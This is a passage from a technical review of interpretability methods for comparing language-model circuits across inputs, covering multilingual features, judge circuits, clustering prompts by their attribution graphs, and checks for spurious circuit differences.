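Interventions on these prompts provide stronger evidence that the languages share a computation. The researchers replaced the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" also worked in all three languages. But in the synonym experiment, the researchers had to set the new features to about six times their usual strength, so they may have captured only part of the mechanism.

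The middle layers must also carry some information about the language, or the model couldn't answer in the right language. Features that identify the language become active in the first few layers at the prompt's last token. Replacing them changed the language of the answer but preserved its meaning. The features for "large" that the languages share have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones, so English seems to be the default.

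Experiments with other models suggest that the representations languages share in the middle layers don't depend on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compares models trained with different ratios of English to other languages. Shared representations formed even when neither English nor any other language dominated the training data. A small set of language features in the final layers then produced words in a particular language, and changing these features changed the output language.

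Studies agree less about the early layers. Researchers analysed sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B across five languages and found that shared features dominated the early layers, while the middle layers had both shared and language-specific ones. Studies may disagree partly because they define early layers differently. Features for punctuation or layout could also produce early overlap in any language, and a comparison with unrelated texts would help to rule this out.

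### The same question about two cities

In a forum post, a researcher compared Gemma 2 2B's attribution graphs for two prompts that differ by one word, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "The capital of the state containing Oakland is". After selecting the most influential nodes, the researcher had 39 features for the Dallas prompt, 25 of which (64%) also appeared for the Oakland prompt.

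| Layers | Features in common, as a share of the smaller set |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 80–92% |
| 7–12 | 67–100% |
| 16–22 | 0–50% |

This study is very small, with one main pair of prompts in one small model. The 39 features are spread over 23 layers, fewer than two per layer on average, so a 50% overlap in a late layer could mean one shared feature out of two. The researcher also reports an overall overlap of 12.8%, which seems to come from dividing 25 by 195, the 39 features counted once for each of five test prompts.

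The high overlap in early layers is expected because the two prompts have almost identical wording. Seven of the 39 features are in layer 0 and respond to the word "is", which both prompts contain. The low overlap in later layers is also expected, because eleven features in layers 7 to 22 promote "Austin" and the model needs different ones to answer "Sacramento".

The model may still follow the same steps for both cities, from the city to its state to the state's capital. An exact comparison counts the Texas and California features as different, although each identifies the state. Matching features by their role in the answer would show this similarity, but it relies on the analyst's labels, which the forum study didn't test with interventions.

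### Judging tasks

Developers often use language models to grade text, but a model's judgment can change with the answer format. In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but output "No" when asked whether they were similar.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of this inconsistency in five open models. They traced circuits for five tasks, including judging grammar, the similarity of two sentences and the sentiment of reviews. Each prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The attribution scores estimated how much each edge affected the expected rating (the average of the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities).

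When each circuit had 200 edges, the circuits for any two tasks in Gemma-3-12B shared about half or more of their components. Across the models, the overlap was concentrated in the middle and late layers. A plausible explanation is that the model processes different kinds of text separately at first, then forms a general estimate of quality that it can convert into a number.

But the common answer format could explain the late overlap too, since every task required a digit from 1 to 5. Feldhus and colleagues therefore also traced the same questions with verbal answers, such as yes or no. For the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, they analysed 17 attention heads:

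- 3 appeared in the circuits for both formats.
- 9 appeared only in the rating circuit.
- 5 appeared only in the yes-or-no circuit.

They call the common part of the two circuits the Latent Evaluator and say the remaining parts convert its judgment into a particular answer format. The three common heads are in layers 45, 46 and 47, the last three of the model's 48 layers, and format-specific heads are typically late as well, so the two functions are less clearly separated by depth. A layer-by-layer count can't distinguish judging from formatting if both happen in the same layers.

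Each comparison also holds something constant. Two rating tasks have the same answer format, and two versions of one question have the same text. Comparing grammar ratings with yes-or-no answers about sentiment would remove both similarities.

To test whether the common components carry the judgment, Feldhus and colleagues copied their activity from a prompt that received the top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that the model would otherwise have answered negatively. In Qwen2.5-7B, this produced a positive answer in at least 99% of cases on three tasks with enough examples to be informative. In Gemma-3-27B, it worked 96.8% of the time for sentence similarity but less than 6% of the time for the other four tasks. Feldhus and colleagues attribute most failures to the format-specific parts, but acknowledge that the common components' activity might itself depend on the format.

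The shared components could also be ones that nearly every task uses. To test this, the researchers removed a set of two to nine MLP blocks and at most three attention heads from each of the five models. In three models, the set included no attention heads. In four models, removing the set damaged performance on almost every knowledge test less than removing an equally large random set of heads and MLP blocks, which suggests that the components aren't just general-purpose. They aren't used only for judging, however, because removing them still lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge from 78% to 48%.

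### Grammar and reasoning

Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain's language network is separate from its regions for reasoning. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for a similar separation in five language models. They compared five formal tasks, which concern grammar and word meaning, with five functional ones, which require a model to recall facts, reason or track a situation. Verb agreement is a formal task, and IOI is a functional one.

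Each task's circuit was the smallest one found by EAP-IG, using 500 examples, that reached a faithfulness of at least 85%. On average, the circuits contained between 0.71% and 3% of a model's edges, depending on the task. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two formal tasks, and 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal and a functional task. The formal tasks therefore didn't share a clearly separate set of edges.

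All the prompts contained English, so Hanna and colleagues added two more tasks, arithmetic and repeating random tokens. These had an average index of 0.09 with the formal tasks. Some overlap remains even when one task involves almost no language.

The edges that appeared in every circuit were spread across the whole depth of the models, and nearly all of them connected one MLP block to another. Every MLP block appeared in every circuit. Hanna and colleagues call this common network an "MLP backbone". Its spread across the layers suggests that the overlap does not come only from basic processing of the prompt. If it did, the common edges should be in the early layers.

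The backbone doesn't explain all the overlap. Removing it cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the remaining edges overlapped almost as much, in proportion, as the original circuits, with the median index falling only from 0.11 to 0.10. The removed edges must have included some that weren't common to every circuit, because two equally large circuits that shared at least half their edges would have had an index of at least 0.33.

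The large size of the units also helps explain why the sharing extends across all layers, since two tasks that use the same MLP block count as sharing it even if the block does different work for each. When Hanna and colleagues instead counted individual coordinates of each component's output, overlap was low between nearly all tasks.

Running one task's circuit on another gave some evidence of a division between formal and functional tasks that the edge counts had not shown. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 across the two groups. These scores are all low, but a clustering analysis separated the formal tasks from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when the circuits were made of whole components or output coordinates. Each test used a complete circuit, so the results can't show which layers were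 responsible for the division.

### Why the patterns differ

The results are compatible because the inputs had different things in common and the researchers counted different units.

| Inputs | What they have in common | What the researchers counted | Where the overlap was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations | Meaning | Features active anywhere in the text | Middle layers |
| Dallas and Oakland | Nearly all the words, and the steps needed | The most influential features | Mostly early layers |
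| Judging tasks | A judgment of quality and a rating format | Edges that affect the expected rating, and their components | Middle and late layers |
| Grammar and reasoning | Mostly general processing of text | Edges that affect the right answer | All layers, mostly between MLP blocks |

Measured overlap also depends on the choice of baseline. The translation study counted every active feature, including those that respond only to particular words. Feldhus and colleagues scored the difference between a clean and a corrupted prompt, so two tasks could show no early overlap even if they began with the same instructions and the model processed them in the same way.

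By the same reasoning, a French version of the Dallas question should use different early features from the English version but many of the same middle ones. The two should stay similar near the output, because "Austin" is the same word in both languages. If they differed there, the late features would have to depend on the language of the prompt as well as on the answer.

### Different tokens, different circuits

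A layer also processes many tokens at once and may do different work at each. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", become active at the line break. In the couplet the researchers tested, changing these features affected the final word only if they made the change at the line break. Adding up activity across tokens would combine this planning with the later work of writing each word.

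An invented example shows how such totals can mislead. The model uses the same two attention heads on two prompts, and the table gives each head's attribution score at two tokens.

| Head | Prompt | At the repeated name | At the last token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The totals suggest that the model uses head A in the same way on both prompts, although A acts at different tokens in each. They also suggest that the model uses head B only on prompt 2, although B has the same effect at the repeated name in both prompts.

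Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found that letting positive and negative scores cancel across tokens substantially changes which edges seem important. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they ranked edges by the sum of the absolute scores at each token, then by a sum that let positive and negative scores cancel within each prompt. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they repeated one ranking on different subsets of the data.

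Totals can also favour edges with small effects at many tokens over edges with a large effect at one. An edge that scores 1 at each of 14 tokens outranks one that scores 10 at a single token. When Haklay and colleagues ranked edges by their largest score at any token instead of their total, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets of the data. They didn't measure overlap between inputs, but edges with weak effects everywhere could make unrelated prompts look more similar than they are.

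Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each token and also scores the connections through which attention heads move information between tokens. On a task that asks GPT-2 small to complete a war's end date, the resulting circuits needed orders of magnitude fewer edges to reach similar faithfulness than circuits that don't distinguish token positions.

To compare prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another can both be labelled as the subject. They then add up the scores within each span and compare spans with the same label. A language model can choose and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels.

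The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, which is a problem for ABBA and BABA prompts because their first two names are swapped. Labelling the names by their order would match Mary in one prompt with John in the other. An analyst could trace the prompts separately and then match the names by role. Even then, of the first two names, an edge from the answer to the repeated name would be possible only in the ABBA prompt, because information in these models can't move from later tokens to earlier ones.

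Feldhus and colleagues found their judge circuits with PEAP, a position-aware tracing method, but dropped the token positions when they calculated overlap between tasks. A component could therefore count as common to two tasks even if it acted on the text in one and on the instructions in the other.

### Interpreting the shape of a profile

How the overlap changes across layers can suggest an explanation, but each pattern could also have a less interesting cause that the analyst should rule out.

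| Shape | What it may mean | Less interesting cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate early, then merge | Different wording leads to the same computation | Both prompts need the same answer format | Compare with an unrelated prompt that needs the same format |
| Shared early, then split | The computations begin alike and then diverge | The prompts contain the same words | Reword one prompt without changing its meaning |
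| Shared throughout | Both inputs use the same circuit | The units are large, or nearly every prompt uses them | Trace an unrelated prompt and repeat the comparison with smaller units |
| Separate throughout | The inputs use different circuits | The comparison matches the wrong tokens | Match tokens by role and compare two paraphrases of one prompt |

The rewording test could be applied to the Dallas and Oakland prompts by changing one to "Oakland is in a state whose capital is". A fall in early-layer overlap would suggest that much of the original overlap came from the wording. If the middle layers still shared as many features, that would strengthen the case for a common computation. The late layers would probably still differ, because the answers would still be Austin and Sacramento.

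A profile can also combine these shapes. Translations of a prompt merge in the middle layers and separate again near the output, so their early and late differences need separate explanations. An analyst could test the late separation by comparing translated questions whose answer is a number. If these prompts no longer separated near the output, the need to produce words in different languages probably caused the late separation in the original prompts.

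## Grouping inputs by the circuits they use

Comparing prompts in pairs works for a few prompts, but a thousand prompts make nearly 500,000 pairs. With that many prompts, an analyst usually wants to know whether they all use one circuit or fall into groups that use different circuits. A task circuit can't show this, because the usual method averages the prompts' scores before anyone has checked that the prompts are alike.

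### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks, two-number addition and entity binding, to see what the averaging hides. In entity binding, a model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what one of the boxes contains. The researchers traced three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with EAP-IG, using 600 prompts for each and keeping the top 5% of edges.

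| Circuit traced on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works for both tasks, but neither task's own circuit works for the other. Someone who saw only the last row could easily conclude that the model handles both tasks the same way.

The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of parts from the arithmetic and entity-binding circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

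Because all three circuits have the same number of edges, these shares also mean that the mixed circuit contains 43% of the arithmetic circuit and 83% of the entity-binding circuit. It is still as faithful on arithmetic as the complete arithmetic circuit, which must therefore include many edges the task doesn't need. Llama has roughly a million edges, and a limit of 5% leaves room for two mechanisms. A tighter limit might have forced the method to drop part of one.

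The contrast was largest in GPT-2 small. A circuit for continuing a repeated list of names scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than corrupting everything, but a circuit from an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. When IOI made up only 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit was 88% as faithful on IOI as IOI's own circuit, and at 40% it was equally faithful. Averaging over prompts is more likely to miss a mechanism that only a small minority of them use.

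Mixing can sometimes be detected. When Rai and colleagues used plain EAP instead of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding scored 0.71 on arithmetic and only 0.08 on entity binding. Scoring the two kinds of prompt separately would have revealed the problem, but prompts in an ordinary dataset aren't labelled by kind.

### The transfer test

To look for several mechanisms within one task, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, most of which changed one thing about the prompts. In one variant of IOI, "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names. In eight variants of entity binding, the model reads a list of eight boxes, and the question is always about the first box in one variant, the second in another, and so on. They traced a circuit for each variant and ran it on other variants of the same task.

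This transfer test compares the borrowed circuit with the variant's own:

shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

Here f is faithfulness, C_i is the circuit traced on variant i, and D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j. If a circuit traced on another variant scores 0.6 on D_j, the shortfall is large when variant j's own circuit scores 0.9 and zero when it also scores 0.6.

Small shortfalls can arise by chance, so the researchers estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random samples from the variant's 200 test prompts, scored its own circuit on both, and repeated this 2,000 times. The floor is the difference between the two scores that only 5% of the repeats exceeded. A transfer counts as a failure if the shortfall is larger than both variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 points, or 0.056 on the faithfulness scale.

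Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants:

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

These totals aren't an estimate of how often tasks in general contain several mechanisms, because 101 of the pairs come from entity binding and the pairs aren't independent. The eight box positions make 28 pairs in each of two models, so one unusual circuit affects seven of that model's 28 pairs.

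### What one-way transfer can mean

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first box scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. The eighth box's circuit does transfer to questions about the first, scoring 1.22 compared with 0.80 for the first box's own circuit.

Rai and colleagues offer two interpretations of such a pair. The mechanism for the eighth box may include everything needed for the first, plus something more. Or the two mechanisms may be distinct but overlap enough for one circuit to cover both variants.

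Their detailed scores suggest that one of the circuits may simply be a bad trace. They also varied whether a comma or a full stop separates the items in the list. In Qwen, the circuit from the full-stop prompts scores only 0.45 on those prompts, while the circuit from the comma prompts scores 1.07 on them. The full-stop circuit also does badly on the comma prompts, so this pair counts as one-way. But a variant is poor evidence for a second mechanism if another variant's circuit explains its prompts better than its own circuit does.

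The test is also one-sided, because it doesn't penalise a circuit for scoring too high. A circuit that Rai and colleagues traced on lists of eight boxes scores 1.98 on lists of two, while the circuit traced on lists of two scores 1.11. The test counts this as a successful transfer, although a circuit that overshoots this far doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

The seven pairs that transfer in neither direction are the best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of them compare IOI with names to IOI with letters, each in a different model. Another compares two harder versions of IOI in Llama, and the remaining three compare the eighth box with an earlier one.

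Some of these cases are much stronger than others. In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls between names and letters are 27.0 and 12.7 points, against a floor of 4.0. Between the fourth and eighth boxes in Qwen, the shortfall is 30.1 points in one direction but 5.9 in the other, barely above the floor of 5.3. That floor accounts only for variation in the test prompts. The circuit itself would also change if it were retraced on different prompts, since circuits traced on two halves of the same variant's prompts had a Jaccard index of only 0.58. Running each half's circuit on the other half's prompts would give a fairer floor, and the borderline cases might not exceed it.

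The Jaccard index can't replace testing whether circuits transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three have an index of only 0.36, but on each task's prompts, one circuit works as well as the other.

### From attribution scores to groups

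The transfer test needs groups to compare. When the prompts come without labels, the analyst has to find candidate groups first. Rai and colleagues call this approach data-driven circuit discovery (DCD), and the version they tested is DCD-Cluster:

1. Compute an EAP-IG score for every edge on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the highest-scoring edges with a 1 until they account for 99% of the total absolute score. Mark the rest with a 0.
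3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts differ most, to reduce each list of ones and zeros to 20 numbers.
4. Choose the number of groups, K.
5. Sort the prompts with k-means. This method assigns each prompt to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until the assignments settle.
6. Trace one circuit for each group by averaging the scores within it.
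7. Run every group's circuit on new prompts of every kind.

Step 2 ignores how strong the scores are, but Rai and colleagues report similar results without it.

Choosing K is harder. More groups always fit the data more closely, so the researchers used the gap statistic, which asks whether the improvement is larger than it would be for points scattered at random:

Gap(K) = average of log W(K) over random datasets − log W(K) for the prompts

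W(K) measures how far the points lie from the centres of their groups. The rule selects the smallest K for which Gap(K) is at least Gap(K + 1) minus the standard error of Gap(K + 1).

Step 7 also needs a control, because even an arbitrary division of the prompts produces a set of circuits. Rai and colleagues therefore divided the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and traced a circuit for each group.

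In all three models, DCD-Cluster sorted mixtures of different tasks into groups that each contained prompts from a single task. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits scored near zero on sequence prompts, and its sequence circuits scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, while the circuits from random groups worked on both. However, a person could also sort these prompts by reading them. The method also found more groups than tasks, with seven groups for two tasks in GPT-2 small, seven for three in Qwen, and eleven for four in Llama.

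Separating variants of one task is a more demanding test, and the gap statistic failed it, typically choosing about ten groups when there were two or three variants. The researchers therefore set K to the number of variants, which an analyst with unlabelled prompts wouldn't know.

With that help, DCD-Cluster separated the seven pairs that transfer in neither direction. All the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The groups' circuits showed a clear division between the two variants in four of the seven cases and a weaker one in another. Random groups showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random grouping.

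The grouping made mistakes in both directions. In Qwen, questions about the third and fourth boxes were spread over several groups, although their circuits and the circuit for the eighth box don't transfer to each other. In Llama, sums of two numbers and sums of three were separated without error, although their circuits are interchangeable. Different groups can evidently use different edges to do the same thing.

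### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

Franco and colleagues grouped IOI prompts by their ACC++ circuits, which record the signals behind each head's attention. They wrote 3,000 prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced every prompt that the model answered correctly.

Each circuit was represented as a set of edges, each paired with the direction of the signal it carries, and the distance between two circuits was 1 minus their Jaccard index. Average-linkage clustering then starts with every prompt in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance, which produces a tree. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups beforehand, but still has to decide where to cut the tree.

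The trees for the three models looked quite different:

- GPT-2 small's prompts split cleanly into ABBA and BABA, with no clear subdivision by wording.
- Pythia-160M's prompts formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, and name order made little difference.
- Gemma-2 2B's prompts showed some tendency to separate by name order, but without a sharp boundary, and several groups cut across both order and wording.

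Franco and colleagues separated the kinds of prompt more clearly when they described the circuits in finer units. Using only heads and MLP blocks worked least well, using edges worked better, and using edges with directions worked best.

DCD-Cluster gives some independent support for the result in GPT-2 small, where it also put most ABBA prompts in one group and most BABA prompts in another. In Qwen and Llama, it put both orders in the same group. In the transfer test on GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit transferred better than the ABBA circuit. The BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59, but the ABBA circuit scored only 0.52 on BABA prompts, compared with the BABA circuit's 0.85. So one group's circuit can still work on the other group's prompts even when the groups separate cleanly.

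### What separates the groups

To find out how the groups differ, Franco and colleagues represented each group by the prompt whose circuit has the smallest average distance to the others in the group. For each attention head, they summed the incoming signals and compared the two representatives' totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

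Head 9 of layer 5 and head 9 of layer 9 belong to both circuits. The layer 5 head receives almost identical signals in each. The layer 9 head is the Name Mover Head that relies on a "second item" signal only in BABA prompts. Between the two circuits, the signals arriving at its attending token have a negative similarity, and those at the token it attends to have a similarity near zero. In the BABA representative, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write the "second item" signal at "Kelly" and head 6 of layer 8 writes it at the final "to". The Name Mover Head attends to "Kelly" because the signals at the two tokens match.

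Different heads can also receive nearly the same signals, as head 2 of layer 3 in the BABA circuit and head 7 of layer 4 in the ABBA circuit do. If we compared the circuits only by listing their heads, we would count the Name Mover Head as shared and these two heads as a difference, but the signals suggest nearly the opposite.

One prompt represents each group, so some of these details may be specific to those prompts. The automatically generated descriptions of the signals are only suggestive.

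A similar comparison in Pythia-160M shows that two groups can differ only slightly. One wording has people "working at" a place and the other has them "commuting to" it. The second wording contains an extra "to", and the model uses head 5 of layer 4 to mark the final "to" as the one that comes before the recipient. The two circuits are otherwise very similar. Pythia's groups may therefore partly reflect extra processing that particular words require, while the model chooses the name in much the same way.

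### The same task in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated IOI prompts into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced them in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the heads and MLP blocks were the same in all four languages, but the signals were less uniform. The 800 prompts separated first by name order and then by language within each order. Spanish and Portuguese prompts mixed more than the others. In Gemma-2 2B, the prompts grouped by language but not by name order.

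The researchers then asked whether related languages have similar circuits. For each of the six language pairs, they averaged the circuit distance over matching prompts and compared it with distances from URIEL+, a database of language properties. In mGPT, circuit distance correlated at 0.83 with differences in syntax and at 0.88 with distance in the language family tree. The correlations for Gemma-2 2B were 0.80 and 0.84.

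There are only six pairs, drawn from four languages. Three of the pairs include English and the other three join two Romance languages, so a single contrast between English and the rest could produce most of the correlation. Related languages also share many words and word pieces, which could make their signals similar even if the model represented nothing about grammar. Adding German and Dutch would show whether the pattern holds in another branch of the language family.

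### A label for every layer

All these methods give a prompt one label for the whole network, although two inputs can be processed alike in some layers and differently in others. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) instead give an input a label at every layer they examine. They run the training data through a network and use k-means to group the activations at each layer separately. At each layer, a new input gets the label of the group whose centre is nearest to its activations. An input that falls into group 2, then group 5, then group 1 has the path 2→5→1. The numbers are arbitrary, so group 1 in one layer is unrelated to group 1 in the next.

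Two inputs are compared by the fraction of layers in which their labels match. As with other overlap measures, a layer-by-layer record of the matches is more informative than the overall fraction.

They tested the method on an image classifier that they had deliberately misled. In its training photographs, 90% of the cats had a red patch and 90% of the dogs a blue one. The classifier was right 96.5% of the time on similar photographs but only 54% of the time when the patches had random colours, so it had learned the patches instead of the animals. With two groups in each of three layers and three groups in the last, 24 paths were possible. Three of them covered nearly all of the 10,000 images:

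| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Almost all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed colours |

The images with mixed colours have the same labels as the red ones for three layers and separate from them only in the last. The first three layers had only two groups each, so a third kind of image had to join one of the others. The shared labels therefore do not establish that the network treats the two kinds alike in those layers. Repeating the analysis with three groups in every layer would show whether the late separation is real.

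The paths can also look more informative than they are. When a classifier sorted celebrity photographs by hair colour, a simple model that saw only the paths reproduced the classifier's decision 90% of the time. But a label from the last layer can nearly reveal the decision by itself, so this figure is little evidence of how informative the earlier labels are.

The labels come from activations, which include information the network never uses for its answer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as statistical correlations that complement circuit analysis. An analyst interested in circuits could still label each input at every layer, but cluster attribution scores instead of activations. The prompts about Dallas and Oakland would then probably share labels in the early layers and have different labels near the output.

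### Hard groups and graded membership

K-means puts every input in exactly one group, even an input that uses two circuits at once. In the invented three-layer network at the start, input w uses the left chain, y and z use the right chain, and x uses both, with equal total scores. Once the scores are reduced to ones and zeros, x differs from each of w, y and z in three units.

With two groups, k-means puts x with w, because the squared distances from the centres then add up to 1.5, compared with 2 if x joins y and z. The label x gets depends on what else is in the dataset. If the dataset had contained two inputs like w and only one like y, k-means would have put x with y instead.

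The silhouette score identifies such cases. For each input, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With Jaccard distances, y and z score 1, w scores 0.5, and x scores 0, which means that it lies exactly on the boundary.

Graded membership records how strongly each input belongs to every group. The simplest measure is the share of an input's attribution score that falls on each group's units. The shares are 100% and 0% for w, and 50% each for x. This works because the two chains have no units in common. Circuits for real groups share many units, so nearly every input will seem to belong partly to every group unless the analyst first sets aside the shared core.

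The questions about eight boxes show why neither description always fits. The table shows how far the circuit for the first box falls short when it is used on questions about the other seven.

| Box in question | Shortfall in Qwen | Shortfall in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 3rd | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 4th | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 5th | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 6th | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 7th | 0.23 | 0.24 |
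| 8th | 0.66 | 0.39 |

In Llama, the shortfall hardly changes up to the fifth box and then grows steadily, so any boundary would be arbitrary. In Qwen, it varies without a clear trend up to the seventh box and then jumps. Grouping by edges alone would miss this jump because the edges in Qwen change gradually. Their Jaccard index is 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring boxes and falls steadily to 0.41 for the first and eighth. In both models, DCD-Cluster isolated the first and eighth boxes and spread the boxes between them across the remaining groups.

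An input can land between two groups because it uses both groups' circuits, because it uses units in neither, or because its trace is noisy. Running the two circuits on that input, separately and then combined, helps distinguish these cases. If one circuit alone restores the full logit difference, the input probably belongs to that group and the trace was noisy. If each circuit restores part of the difference and the two together restore all of it, as they would for x, the input uses both. If even the combined circuit restores much less than the full difference, the input needs units that are in neither.

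## Testing whether different circuits do different work

Two circuits can differ in many edges and still be interchangeable, like Llama's circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three. Before concluding that two inputs use different computations, an analyst has to check whether the tracing method could have produced the difference in edges.

### How tracing can create a difference

ACDC, an automatic tracing method from 2023, starts with the whole network and tests its edges one at a time. It replaces each edge's value with the value from a corrupted prompt and deletes the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold.

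Suppose edges X and Y carry the same information, so either one is enough for the model, and ACDC deletes edges whose corruption changes the output by less than 0.001. On one set of prompts, corrupting X changes the output by 0.0009. ACDC deletes X, and Y then becomes essential. On a second set, corrupting X changes the output by 0.0011, so X stays. ACDC then deletes Y, because the output hardly depends on Y while X is in place. The two circuits differ, although the model used both edges on both sets of prompts.

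The order of testing also affects which edges end up in the circuit. The heads in a layer run in parallel, so no order is more correct than another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) varied this order for IOI in GPT-2 small while keeping the threshold fixed. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Only 174 edges appeared in all of them, and 608 appeared in at least one.

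EAP-IG scores all edges at once, so it has no such order, but its results depend on the sample of prompts. Rai and colleagues found this when they traced circuits on two halves of one variant's prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier work that found gradient-based scores vary widely between inputs.

Each way of producing a false difference calls for its own test:

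| Possible source of the difference | Test |
|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | Trace new prompts of the same kind and measure how much the circuits differ |
| The order of testing, or a random starting point | Change only the order or the starting point |
| A choice between substitutes | Run each circuit on the other group's prompts |
| Circuits of different sizes | Repeat the comparison with equally large circuits and with neighbouring cut-offs |
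| Different kinds of corrupted prompt | Corrupt both groups in the same way and trace them again |
| A search that rewards only the right answer | Require the circuit to match the model's full output, then intervene on the intact model |

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a task in which the required computation stays the same while the words change. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target word.

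In four of the five conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the models' training text. Within each band, the most common words are about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. Each band has 703 lowercase words and the same distribution of word lengths. The fifth condition, the control, draws from all four bands and uses common words more often, as ordinary text does.

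The researchers drew three independent samples of prompts for each condition. They used ACDC to trace a circuit on each sample in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models predicted the target at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, did so only 30% to 67% of the time, so its results are harder to interpret.

In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were larger, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because two samples from one band already gave quite different circuits, and changing the band added little to that difference.

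| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain on own band, in points | Gain on other bands, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The last two columns come from a test of what the edges that differ between circuits do. The researchers took the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and added edges specific to one band. They then measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. The gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. If the added edges were specialized for that band, they would have helped the others much less. In Pythia-1.4B,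 adding an equal number of random edges raised accuracy by only one point.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in every model, the gain in accuracy equals the gap between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that they added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, including those it shares with two or three other conditions. If so, the test mainly shows that whole circuits transfer between bands.

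Only 1% to 2% of the exclusive edges appeared in all three samples, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges in the universal core. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to close at least 99% of the gap between the universal core and the full circuit, which leaves almost nothing for edges found in only one or two conditions to contribute.

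The universal core alone is a poor guide to what the circuits share. It reached 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Random choices between interchangeable edges can explain this. If ACDC picks one of two such edges at random in each of the five conditions, the probability that it picks the same one every time is only 1 in 16. Usually, then, neither edge enters the universal core, even though one of them must appear in at least three conditions.

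### What the copying experiment leaves open

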